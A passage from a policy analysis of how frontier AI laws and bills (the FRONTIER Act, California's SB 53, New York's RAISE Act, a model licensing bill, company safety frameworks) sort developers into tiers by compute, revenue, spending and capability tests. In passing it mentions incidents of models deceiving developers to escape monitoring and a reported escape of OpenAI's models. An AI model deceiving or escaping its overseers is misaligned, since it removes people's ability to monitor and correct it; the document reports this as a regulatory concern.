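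Two tiers could handle this better. Suppose both thresholds start at 10^26, and the lower one falls threefold each year while the upper one rises fivefold. After three years they are at 3.7 × 10^24 and 1.25 × 10^28. The heaviest duties then apply only to the largest models, and lighter ones to every model that might have the known dangerous capability. But the lower tier would contain many models. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models probably above 10^23, and some of them would also be above 3.7 × 10^24. A regulator couldn't tell from compute alone which models in the tier were dangerous, so it would have to test them if it wanted to treat them differently.

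### What the count leaves out

Even an up-to-date threshold can misjudge a model, because developers have ways to add capability that may not show up in the count.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, called the teacher. A small model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations may pick up much of the skill of a teacher that took 2 × 10^26. Under the FRONTIER Act, the compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Training a distilled model from scratch doesn't modify the teacher, so the teacher's compute probably wouldn't count. The EU AI Act's recitals count synthetic data generation, which includes the operations used to write the teacher's answers. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, directly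 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million.

Distillation may also make the estimates of g too low for some developers. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their calculation because compute from outside the final training run would have distorted the results. A developer with access to a strong teacher model could reach the same capability with less training compute than they estimate.

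Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, can add a lot of capability after the first stage of training. Ho and colleagues found that every model to advance the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. A forecast based on the trend up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated later progress.

Counting reinforcement learning, as the FRONTIER Act does, closes one gap but makes the tier less predictable. A developer that uses 0.9 × 10^26 operations in the first stage and adds 0.2 × 10^26 later crosses the threshold during the later training, perhaps while updating a model that customers already use. The wording could also cover a small company that fine-tunes someone else's model. If the original took 2 × 10^26 operations and the company adds a few hours of training, the combined count is over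 the threshold. Under SB 1047, by contrast, a fine-tuned version counted as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

Developers and users can also use more compute when the model answers, by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. This improves the results without adding to the training compute. Two customers with the same model may therefore have access to quite different capabilities, and a tier based on training compute doesn't reflect the difference.

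### Who can move the line

Both kinds of drift are fast, so someone must have the power to correct a compute threshold. The laws and bills differ on who has that power.

| Law or bill | Threshold | Who can change it | Possible direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Up or down |
| 2024 Senate bill | 10^26 | Congress, with recommendations from the Commerce Secretary | Up or down |
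| SB 1047 | 10^26 and $100 million | A state agency for compute, from 2027; the legislature for cost, apart from inflation | Up or down |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | California's legislature, with yearly recommendations from a state department | Up or down |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | 10^26 | The regulator can raise it; only Congress can lower it | Up only, without a new law |

The EU has the most flexible power in force to update a compute threshold. Under the Act, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary, for reasons such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. In California, the department can only advise on changes, which require a new statute that may take a year or more to pass.

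Under the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary of commerce "may by regulation increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but no provision allows a decrease. The under secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and determine "whether an increase is warranted". The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill from Rep. Trahan's office also mentions only a power to increase them.

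The bill doesn't let the under secretary lower the compute threshold below 10^26 operations, which is hard to reconcile with its own criteria. The under secretary must set each threshold at the level most likely to include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, and must take into account advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower a compute threshold. If a dangerous capability came to need only 3.7 × 10^24 operations, the under secretary could only leave the threshold at 10^26 and ask Congress to change the law.

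According to the summary, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier developer's work on a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. "Frontier developer" and "frontier model" both depend on the 10^26 threshold, so this emergency power wouldn't cover a smaller model, however dangerous it was. The July version also barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in several areas of catastrophic risk, which would have made it hard for states to cover such models themselves. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues report that it no longer overrides stronger state laws.

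A power to raise the compute threshold but not lower it also discourages officials from raising it. An under secretary who raised the threshold to 10^27 and then discovered a dangerous model at 5 × 10^26 would have no clear authority to lower it again. A cautious official might therefore never raise it, and developers well behind the frontier would stay covered.

One reasonable argument for the restriction is that lowering the line imposes duties on developers that Congress chose not to regulate, while raising it only relieves them, so legislators may want to keep the decision to lower it for themselves. The restriction would also protect small developers from an agency that kept extending its reach. But Congress would have to act quickly whenever a capability needed less training compute than before, and it hasn't yet passed any of these bills. A better compromise would let the regulator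 lower the line temporarily, with the change lapsing unless Congress confirmed it.

The bill's minimum timetable would be slow even if the regulator could both raise and lower the thresholds. A change takes effect at least 180 days after the final rule. Over two years and 180 days, the compute needed for a capability falls about 15-fold if g is 3, and almost 90-fold if g is 6. The regulator could review the thresholds more often than every two years, but the bill doesn't require it.

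A regulator that wants to lower the compute threshold also needs evidence that smaller models have become dangerous. Training compute can't provide that evidence, so someone has to run capability evaluations on models below the threshold, whose developers may have no duty to cooperate. The regulator therefore needs evaluations to set the threshold, even though it can assign licensees to tiers without them. An agency could test a sample of models each year, which would take far less work than testing every licensee's model before assigning its tier.

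## Tiers set by revenue and spending

US frontier laws use training compute to decide which developers they cover, then use a developer's size to decide how much it must do. Revenue and spending already appear in a company's accounts, so a regulator can assign a tier without testing a model or reconstructing a training run. Entity-based regulation applies rules to a company because of the kind of company it is, regardless of what its individual models can do.

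### The $500 million line in state law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. A covered developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates (companies under common control) had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue unrelated to AI also counts.

| Duty under SB 53 | Revenue of $500 million or less | Revenue above $500 million |
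|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from punishing whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, and provide an anonymous reporting channel |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Summarise tests for catastrophic risk when releasing a model | No | Yes |
| Report regularly on risks from internal use of models | No | Yes |
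| Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

A smaller developer has to tell the public what its model is for, but not whether it checked the model for dangerous capabilities. It also risks little by ignoring the law, since the civil penalties apply only to large developers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue threshold. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that developers above the threshold must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The state has already opened registration for these developers.

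The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models, whatever their revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's and replaced the spending test with a revenue test. The change moved well-funded laboratories with little revenue into the tier with lighter requirements.

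Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, places more requirements on companies above the $500 million revenue threshold. California requires these companies to write a safety plan and follow it. Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028, the first state law to do so, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

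CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on rules that require developers to implement and publish safety frameworks. The three state laws impose such rules, but only on companies with enough revenue.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Congress's own size tiers began with the draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the draft followed months of negotiation. Obernolte had long wanted a Democratic partner for a bill that would override state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support such a bill.

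The draft had two classes of developer, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* lists as "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Both had a revenue floor, so a company funded entirely by investors could have trained a frontier model without having any obligations under the draft.

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. They removed the revenue floor from the lowest class, added a third class at the top and set a spending test for the upper two. They also cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. The new bill omits the whistleblower protections that DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists among the draft's provisions.

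The sponsors also changed how the bill treated state laws. The June draft would have barred state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill's bar had no end date but was narrower, covering new duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the laws the bar targeted. If the July version had passed, the federal tiers would have replaced the states' $500 million threshold.

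### What each federal tier requires

Let R be the gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates over the past 36 months, and E their spending on AI development over the same period. The July bill sorts every developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations as follows.

| Tier | Test | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None beyond compute | Publish a report on each model it deploys; report safety incidents |
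| Large frontier developer | R above $50 million and E of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | R above $5 billion and E of at least $10 billion | Submit to continuing assessment by an independent verification organization |

The duties are cumulative, so a very large developer must meet every duty in the table. The tests apply again on the first day of each month. Once the bill's initial deadlines have passed, a company that moves up a tier has 90 days to meet most of the heavier duties.

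A developer in the lowest tier must report unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model, or a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if that deception materially raises catastrophic risk. It must report these incidents even if no one has been harmed. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Representative Erin Houchin, one of the sponsors, pointed to the escape of OpenAI's models that same week as an incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

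In the middle tier, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The penalty for operating without registering is $10,000 a day. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers only the company's identity, offices, main owners and contact people, and the bill lists no ground for rejecting a complete statement. A government that wanted a real licence could keep the same tiers and make registration depend on the company's security and safety practices.

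The middle and top tiers differ in what the outside examiner assesses. A large developer's yearly auditor determines whether the company has followed its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass if the framework meets federal minimum requirements. For a very large developer, the independent verification organization assesses whether the framework and precautions are adequate, which under the bill means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The organization reports to the government at least every six months, and more often if it thinks the danger warrants it. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

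The Secretary can issue emergency orders to developers in any tier, but only the top tier has an examiner with a duty to warn of danger. Provisional orders last 45 days and final orders last 90, and the Secretary has to justify an order if the developer contests it.

Capability evaluations do not affect which tier a developer is in. A large developer's framework must still set risk thresholds and explain how the company tests its models against them, but a mistaken result would not move the company to a lighter tier.

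### The autumn revision

Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, though Trahan has said the two are still talking. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill shares the basic structure of the MONITOR and SAFE AI bills and, like MONITOR, leaves testing to independent verification organizations. But it is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

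Because the revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws, a company could be large under one law and small under another. It might need a federal audit while California treated it as a small developer, or need a framework in New York while in the lowest federal tier. The company would have to do a separate calculation for each law, since the state laws use one year's revenue and the July bill uses three years of revenue and spending.

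### Three companies, two rules

Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have each trained models using more than 10^26 operations. Alder is a research laboratory with wealthy backers and no products. Birch is a young company with its first customers. Cedar is an established developer. The figures cover the past 36 months, and the federal tiers come from the July bill.

| Company | Revenue | AI spending | FRONTIER Act tier | $500 million revenue rule |
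|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $0 | $12 billion | Frontier developer (lightest) | Below the line |
| Birch | $60 million | $1.2 billion | Large (middle) | Below the line |
| Cedar | $6 billion | $11 billion | Very large (heaviest) | Above the line |

Birch can't have had $500 million of revenue in any one year, because its revenue over three years totaled only $60 million. Cedar's revenue averaged $2 billion a year, so it is above the state threshold unless its sales have fallen sharply.

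The revenue rule puts Alder and Birch together. The FRONTIER Act separates them, but in the wrong order. Alder has the fewest duties of the three companies, even though it has spent ten times as much as Birch and more than Cedar. A company must pass both a revenue test and a spending test to reach an upper tier, so the test with the lower result sets its tier. Alder's revenue therefore keeps it in the bottom tier, although its spending would put it in the top one.

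Alder's duties are lighter still in practice. A developer must publish a report on a model only if it makes the model available for others to use, which Alder doesn't do. Alder doesn't have to register either, so the government may never learn that it has trained a model. It also has no safety framework to publish. Its one remaining routine duty is to report incidents, and because it has no outside auditor, it decides for itself whether an incident has occurred.

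There are real companies of this kind. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, the laboratory that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no product. How much compute it has used isn't public. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors improved on their June draft, under which Alder would have owed nothing, but the spending test they added makes no difference to a company without revenue.

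The combined test also delays the top tier for companies that grow fast. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion, $3 billion and $8 billion in three successive years and earns $50 million, $400 million and $2 billion. Its total spending of $12 billion is enough for the top tier, but its total revenue is only $2.45 billion. It will probably reach the required $5 billion in about another year. Until then, it can build some of the world's most expensive models without an independent verification organization.

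### The case for regulating companies

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan make the fullest argument for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). They propose regulating the companies doing the most advanced development, which the law could identify, for example, by annual spending on AI research, with $1 billion as a possible threshold.

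Part of their case is that security and internal governance are properties of the company. A frontier developer runs many models at once, including unreleased ones that its own staff use, and one careless employee or weak network can expose all of them. There is no sensible way to assign a board committee or a locked server room to a particular model, as a model-by-model rule would require.

They also argue that a model's technical features make a poor trigger, partly because compute thresholds go out of date. A company's place among the biggest spenders changes more slowly. A developer that expects to spend $3 billion next year knows its tier in advance and can hire security staff accordingly.

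Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act put more weight on sparing small companies. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin praises the bill for "tying coverage to substantial AI research and development investments" and for avoiding "one-size-fits-all mandates". This fairly describes how the bill treats Birch and Cedar, but not Alder, whose $12 billion of investment doesn't count without sales.

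The sponsors' concern has some merit. Continuing assessment needs staff who can answer an examiner's questions and produce records on request, and Cedar can spread that cost over far more revenue than Birch can. Yet the July bill does not scale its penalties in the same way. A breach of the transparency and reporting rules costs up to $1 million a day, whatever the tier. At the maximum, the penalty would equal a year of Birch's average revenue after 20 days and a year of Cedar's after 2,000.

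The top tier also depends on independent verifiers, a profession that barely exists. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill for relying on "a competitive market of independent verifiers". While there are few verifiers, it makes sense to assign them to the companies with the most resources and the most models. If they had to assess every frontier developer at once, each assessment would probably be superficial.

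### What size does not measure

Revenue shows that a company can pay for safety work, and it roughly indicates how many people use the company's models, which matters for the risk of public misuse. It does not indicate the risk that weights will be stolen or that a model will escape during internal tests. A developer that gives its weights away may earn very little, and a revenue rule would then place it in the light tier even though anyone can download and modify its model.

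Spending is a better guide, because frontier models are expensive to develop and developers spend the money before the model exists. But an efficient laboratory could train several such models for less than $1 billion. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, a company that devotes half of a $900 million budget to them can afford 4.5 × 10^26 operations. That is enough for four models past the scope line, and the company would still be in the lowest federal tier however much it earned.

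The July bill's definition of AI spending also counts money spent on security and evaluation, so spending more on safety can move a developer into a stricter tier. A developer with $6 billion in revenue that has spent $9.8 billion on building models would cross the $10 billion threshold if it spent another $300 million on protecting and testing them. It would then have to undergo continuing assessment, while a rival with the same training budget that spent little on safety would stay in the middle tier. Few companies will be close enough to the threshold for this to matter, and Congress could fix it by leaving safety spending out of the total.

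The rule on affiliates, which is meant to stop a rich parent from placing its AI work in a small subsidiary, also needs careful drafting. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives defines an affiliate as an entity linked to another "through an intermediary". Read literally, that leaves out a parent that owns a laboratory directly. SB 53 covers both direct and indirect control. Even a well-drafted rule won't cover investors who provide most of a laboratory's money without controlling it, so two equally well-funded laboratories can end up in different tiers because of who owns them.

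All of this makes size a poor measure of danger, but the resulting errors are fairly predictable. A revenue threshold will miss laboratories that have not yet released a product, laboratories that give models away, and nonprofit institutes, while a spending threshold will miss efficient newcomers. Companies near either threshold may also hold down their revenue or spending to stay below it.

### Combining thresholds

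Anthropic's 2025 proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, would define the covered developers by a combination of computing power, computing cost, evaluation performance, annual revenue, and research spending. Its examples of possible thresholds were annual revenue of about $100 million, or research or capital spending of about $1 billion a year.

The "or" in that example changes the result. Alder spends an average of $4 billion a year, so the proposal would cover it. Birch averages $20 million in revenue and $400 million in spending, so it would be exempt unless most of its spending fell in a single year. The FRONTIER Act's upper tiers instead impose heavier duties on Birch than on Alder. Anthropic was sure to exceed both thresholds and would have gained from a rule that also covered its well-funded competitors, but that interest doesn't make Alder's exemption any easier to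 defend.

A hypothetical example illustrates how much depends on whether a rule joins its revenue and spending tests with "and" or "or". Suppose each test misses 20% of dangerous developers and wrongly catches 10% of harmless ones, and the tests' errors are independent.

| Rule for the heavy tier | Dangerous developers missed | Harmless developers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Either test alone | 20% | 10% |
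| Both tests ("and") | 36% | 1% |
| At least one test ("or") | 4% | 19% |

Suppose the revenue and spending tests each catch 80% of dangerous developers, and their errors are independent. If developers must meet both thresholds to enter the heavy tier (an "and" rule), the tier catches 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the dangerous ones. If either threshold is enough (an "or" rule), it catches 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%. In practice the errors will overlap, because revenue and spending tend to rise together, so the real differences between the rules would be smaller.

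Congress had a reason to require both the revenue test and the spending test. Suppose a supermarket chain has $300 billion in revenue over three years, has spent $1.2 billion on AI, and has trained one model just past 10^26 operations. If either test were enough, its grocery sales would put it in the top tier with Cedar. The spending test keeps it in the middle tier, which seems about right.

Using spending alone would sort all four companies better. Alder and Cedar would be in the top tier, and Birch and the supermarket chain in the middle one. It would also match what Franklin praised and what Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. It would still miss the efficient laboratory, which neither spending nor revenue can identify. Of the factors on Anthropic's list, only performance in evaluations could identify it, but the tier would then depend on a test.

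## Tiers set by what a model can do

Some designers accept tiers that depend on tests, because a test can catch an efficient laboratory that has little revenue and uses little compute.

### Why designers want this trigger

Licensing is meant to prevent serious harm, and a capability evaluation measures something closer to that harm than a count of computing operations or dollars spent does. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, found that companies' published thresholds for biology are slight variations on one question: can the model significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats?

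Suppose Model A took 5 × 10^24 operations to train, learned from a stronger model's answers, and can coach a novice through making a pathogen. Model B took 2 × 10^26 operations but can't provide that coaching, because its developer used old methods. A law with a threshold of 10^26 operations covers B but misses A, while a capability trigger puts A in the heavy tier and B in a light one. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* treats capturing the most worrying capabilities without hampering development as the main problem for frontier policy.

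Testing every model thoroughly would be expensive, but low-cost tests can show which models are too weak to need it. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template from a group that evaluates AI models, lets a developer skip the full safeguards if its model is behind the frontier of an earlier date, such as early 2024, and scores well below both frontier models and human experts on low-cost benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a similar shortcut, in which a developer checks whether a new model scores consistently lower than one already evaluated.

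If a regulator has 30 models to sort and a full evaluation takes 60 working days, testing them all takes 1,800 days. If a two-day screen clears 22 of them, the total falls to 540. METR's template excludes models with special training on chemical or biological data from this shortcut, because a model can be weak in general and still be dangerous in one field.

### The Center for AI Policy's bill

The most detailed licensing proposal of this kind is the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, which the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published in April 2024 as a draft for legislators to adopt. *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would create a new federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, to run the system. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) went through the text section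 by section in *RTFB*.

| Concern level | What puts a system there | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Less than 10^24 operations in the final training run | Nothing |
| Medium | At least 10^24 operations, and no ground for a higher level | Register before training and test every month |
| High | A capability that could pose major security risks, or capabilities at or very near the frontier | Get permits |
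| Extremely high | The agency would write a definition within 12 months | The agency would set deployment requirements within 30 months |

Systems would first be sorted by compute, using thresholds the agency could later change. Before training a medium-concern system, the developer would register who was training it and where, its purpose, the most compute it would use, and its final benchmark scores. Mowshowitz found the last item odd, because a model has no scores before it exists. The developer would then run the benchmarks every month. If the system reached 80% on any listed benchmark, it would become a high-concern system, and the developer would have to stop training and report it.

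A high-concern system needs four kinds of permit, for the hardware, the training run, possession of the weights, and deployment. Each permit is narrow. A hardware permit covers one collection of chips, and a deployment permit covers one final version of a model and one set of users. A substantial change to the chips, the model, or the users requires a new application.

Three judges, picked at random and advised by private technical evaluators, would score each application against published criteria and decide it within 60 days. The criteria for deployment include evidence that the model behaves as intended, the developer's ability to monitor it and shut it down, and the danger that it could help with biological weapons or hacking. The criteria for the weights include how dangerous they are, which in effect divides the high tier into further, unnamed tiers.

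The judges would also consider the applicant's reputation and its record of forecasting capabilities. Mowshowitz objected that a developer could spend heavily on a system without knowing what score would be enough, and that officials could favour companies they liked. A capability trigger doesn't prevent this discretion, because it determines only who has to apply.

The bill specified little about the top level. In defining it, the agency would consider whether a system's architecture was fundamentally safe, whether its developer had mathematical proof that it was aligned, and whether it was inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction, copy itself, or speed up science enough to threaten national security. Mowshowitz expected any system that belonged at this level to fail all of these tests, which would make the level a ban in practice. The deadlines also allowed 18 months in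 which the level would have a definition but no deployment requirements of its own.

#### From medium to high concern

Suppose a developer plans a general-purpose model, Heron, that will take 3 × 10^25 operations to train. It rents 5,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so training will take about 174 days and cost about $42 million. No US state frontier law would cover Heron, because its training compute is well below 10^26 operations. Under the Center's bill, Heron starts as a medium-concern system, and the developer registers its plan.

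| Monthly test | Best score on a listed benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | Training continues |
| 2 | 61% | Training continues |
| 3 | 70% | Training continues |
| 4 | 77% | Training continues |
| 5 | 82% | Training stops |

After the fifth test, with about 86% of the run complete, the developer has to apply for permits for the hardware, the rest of the training, and the weights it already holds. If the judges take the full 60 days, the idle chips cost $14.4 million, about a third of the budget for the whole run. A developer that expected to cross the threshold would apply early to avoid this cost, so the bill would reward good forecasting even without scoring it.

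Heron may have crossed the threshold at any time since the fourth test, but the permit system would not require high-concern protection for its weights until a permit imposed conditions.

The developer also has a reason to keep Heron's scores down. Under the bill, sabotaging a benchmark score to get less scrutiny would have been only a misdemeanour, with six months to a year in prison, while training after the agency had refused a permit would have been a felony. Mowshowitz argued that faking a low score should be a felony too. That seems right for a system in which the score determines whether anyone examines the developer at all.

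### Objections to the bill and its benchmarks

In Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, Neil Chilson complained that the agency could halt research if a model "proves too competent". Heron shows that the description is fair. Whether it is a fault depends on whether the benchmarks measure danger or just competence. A model that scores 82% on a test of general reasoning may be no help to someone making a weapon.

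Chilson also wrote that the bill would govern systems as harmless as weather forecasting. Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's director, replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* (2024) that the bill explicitly exempted them. Mowshowitz described a fast-track form of less than two pages for weather forecasting, fraud detection, image generation and similar uses, so the burden would be light, but developers would still have to apply. He worried that the fast track sorted systems by intended use, when the danger comes from what they can do. Jules Robins, another reader he quotes, pointed out that a powerful model built for a narrow task, such as predicting supply and demand, might need broad abilities to do that task well.

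Mowshowitz thought 10^24 operations was too low a threshold for medium concern. The threshold would also have limited which systems the tests could cover, because any system below it counted as low-concern whatever it could do, until the agency changed the definition. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^24 in about four years. If it falls sixfold a year, the same drop will happen in about two and a half years.

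The 80% rule goes out of date faster. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, separated models well when the Center published its bill, since GPT-4 had answered only about 39% correctly in late 2023. OpenAI's o3 passed 80% in December 2024, eight months after the bill came out. By early 2025 o3 had also scored about 85% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025). The bill required 80% on only one benchmark, so the easiest on the list would have decided a model's tier. In 2026, tests that were hard in 2024 could still distinguish a small, old model from a frontier one, but they would put every frontier model, and many cheap ones, in the same tier.

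Human expert performance doesn't work as a lasting top threshold, because it can't distinguish between models that have passed it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping to troubleshoot laboratory experiments.

This matters less if the benchmark tests for a fixed danger. A model that can help a novice make a pathogen is as dangerous when 50 models can do it as when only one can, so all 50 belong in the heavy tier. But a score meant to identify models near the frontier stops doing so as the frontier moves. The bill's definition of high concern included both fixed dangers and closeness to the frontier.

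The agency would have reviewed the thresholds for high concern by 1 September each year. Mowshowitz noted that the agency only had to ask whether they were adequate, and wanted it to ask whether they were still necessary. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *RTFB* called the rulemaking "a sort of one-way ratchet", because the agency could make permits harder to get almost freely but had to make findings before making them easier to get, and Chilson made the same complaint. With benchmarks that every new model soon passes, this difference would keep harmless models in the permit system for years.

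Quick updates are also vulnerable in court. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* cites recent Supreme Court doctrine that makes judges less willing to defer to an agency's reading of its statute. To get around this, the Center's bill included a clause stating that Congress meant to delegate broad powers.

The Center for AI Policy (2025) itself moved towards a spending test a year later, when it announced a successor bill that exempts developers that spend less than $1 billion on training. Developers above that threshold need an independent auditor's approval and then a deployment permit. Heron, which cost $42 million to train, would be exempt no matter how well it could design a pathogen.

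### The companies' own tiers

Developers already sort their models by capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of twelve companies and finds that they share capability thresholds, security for model weights, limits on dangerous uses, and conditions for halting deployment. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the usual process, in which a company names a severe risk, sets a threshold, tests the model against it, and adds safeguards if the model has reached the threshold and could enable serious harm without them.

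The best-known examples are Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which are modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The descriptions below are of their 2025 versions.

| Level | What a model can do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic ASL-2 | Has not reached a dangerous threshold | Baseline security and protection against misuse |
| Anthropic ASL-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Stronger protection against theft of the weights, and barriers to weapons-related use |
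| Anthropic ASL-4 | Substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme | Stronger protection again |
| OpenAI High | Amplify existing routes to severe harm | Sufficient safeguards before release |
| OpenAI Critical | Open up new routes to severe harm, without precedent | Safeguards during development as well |

*ASL-3* refers to a set of protections, and a capability threshold determines when a model needs them. Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman notes in *The Checklist* that because Anthropic defines the levels by the protection a model warrants, risk and capability need not rise together.

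#### When a test can't rule the danger out

In 2025 both companies applied a heavy tier to a model without having shown that it belonged there. On 22 May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. It had not established that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, but the model's knowledge had improved enough that Anthropic could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 the same day under ASL-2. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said it did this as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

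A simple calculation supports this. Let p be the probability that a model has a dangerous capability, C the cost of the heavier safeguards, and H the harm they would be expected to prevent if the model has the capability. The safeguards are worth their cost when pH > C, or equivalently when p > C/H. If H is 50 times C, the heavy tier is the right choice for any model with more than a 2% chance of having the capability, so a regulator that waited for proof would apply the safeguards far too late.

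A licensing law could place a model in the heavy tier unless the developer shows that it lacks the capability. An inconclusive test would then lead to more protection, so licensing would still depend on evaluations, but weak ones would undermine it less. The rule would also wrongly place more models in the heavy tier. As frontier models improve, evaluators may be unable to clear any of them. Requirements would then be uniform at the frontier, with all developers there owing the same heavy duties, and the tests would mainly serve to exempt weaker models such as Sonnet 4.

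#### Revisions

The companies can rewrite these tiers at any time. In April 2025, OpenAI cut its four levels to two by dropping Low and Medium. The same revision let the company adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The two levels were still in use in June 2026, when OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached Critical in cybersecurity.

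Anthropic went further in the third version of its policy, in February 2026. It separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and it dropped its earlier promise to stop training if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It promised instead to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. It said it made the changes partly because evaluations often did not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold.

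Competition drove both changes to some degree, since a company that alone keeps strict tiers is at a disadvantage to its competitors. Licensing would remove that pressure among licensees by setting the tiers in law. The tests would still be unclear, and a government would have less access to the models than Anthropic has.

### Capability and risk

Capability is only one part of risk. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an Oxford workshop, defines tiers by expected harm, which also depends on who uses a model, what defences exist, and how well its safeguards work. Two models that are equally good at hacking can pose different risks if one runs on the company's servers with monitoring and anyone can download the other.

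They suggest grading risks by likelihood and severity together. In their example, society might accept an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm but not a 95% chance, and a 1% chance of a serious harm but not a 5% chance. They think cybersecurity is the best place to start, because organisations already report attacks and small incidents are likely to come before large ones. Loss of control over an AI system is much harder to quantify, so they would use scenarios for it, and capability tests where scenarios also fail.

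Caputo and colleagues explain that most existing tiers are based on capability evaluations because these are fairly easy to run. They also note that a test may miss a model's uneven strengths and gives only a lower bound on what the model can do.

They also allow safeguards to move a system into a lower tier, which would cause a problem in licensing. Suppose a filter that blocks questions about pathogens moves a model from the heavy tier to the light one, which doesn't require filters. The developer could then remove the filter. A licensing law can avoid this by basing the tier on what the model can do without safeguards, and counting the safeguards only in the decision whether to allow release.

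Caputo and colleagues think tiers are valuable because they set the response to each level of risk in advance. The Trump administration has not published its review framework, so the public cannot tell in advance how the government would respond to a given level of risk.

### Other proposals with capability tiers

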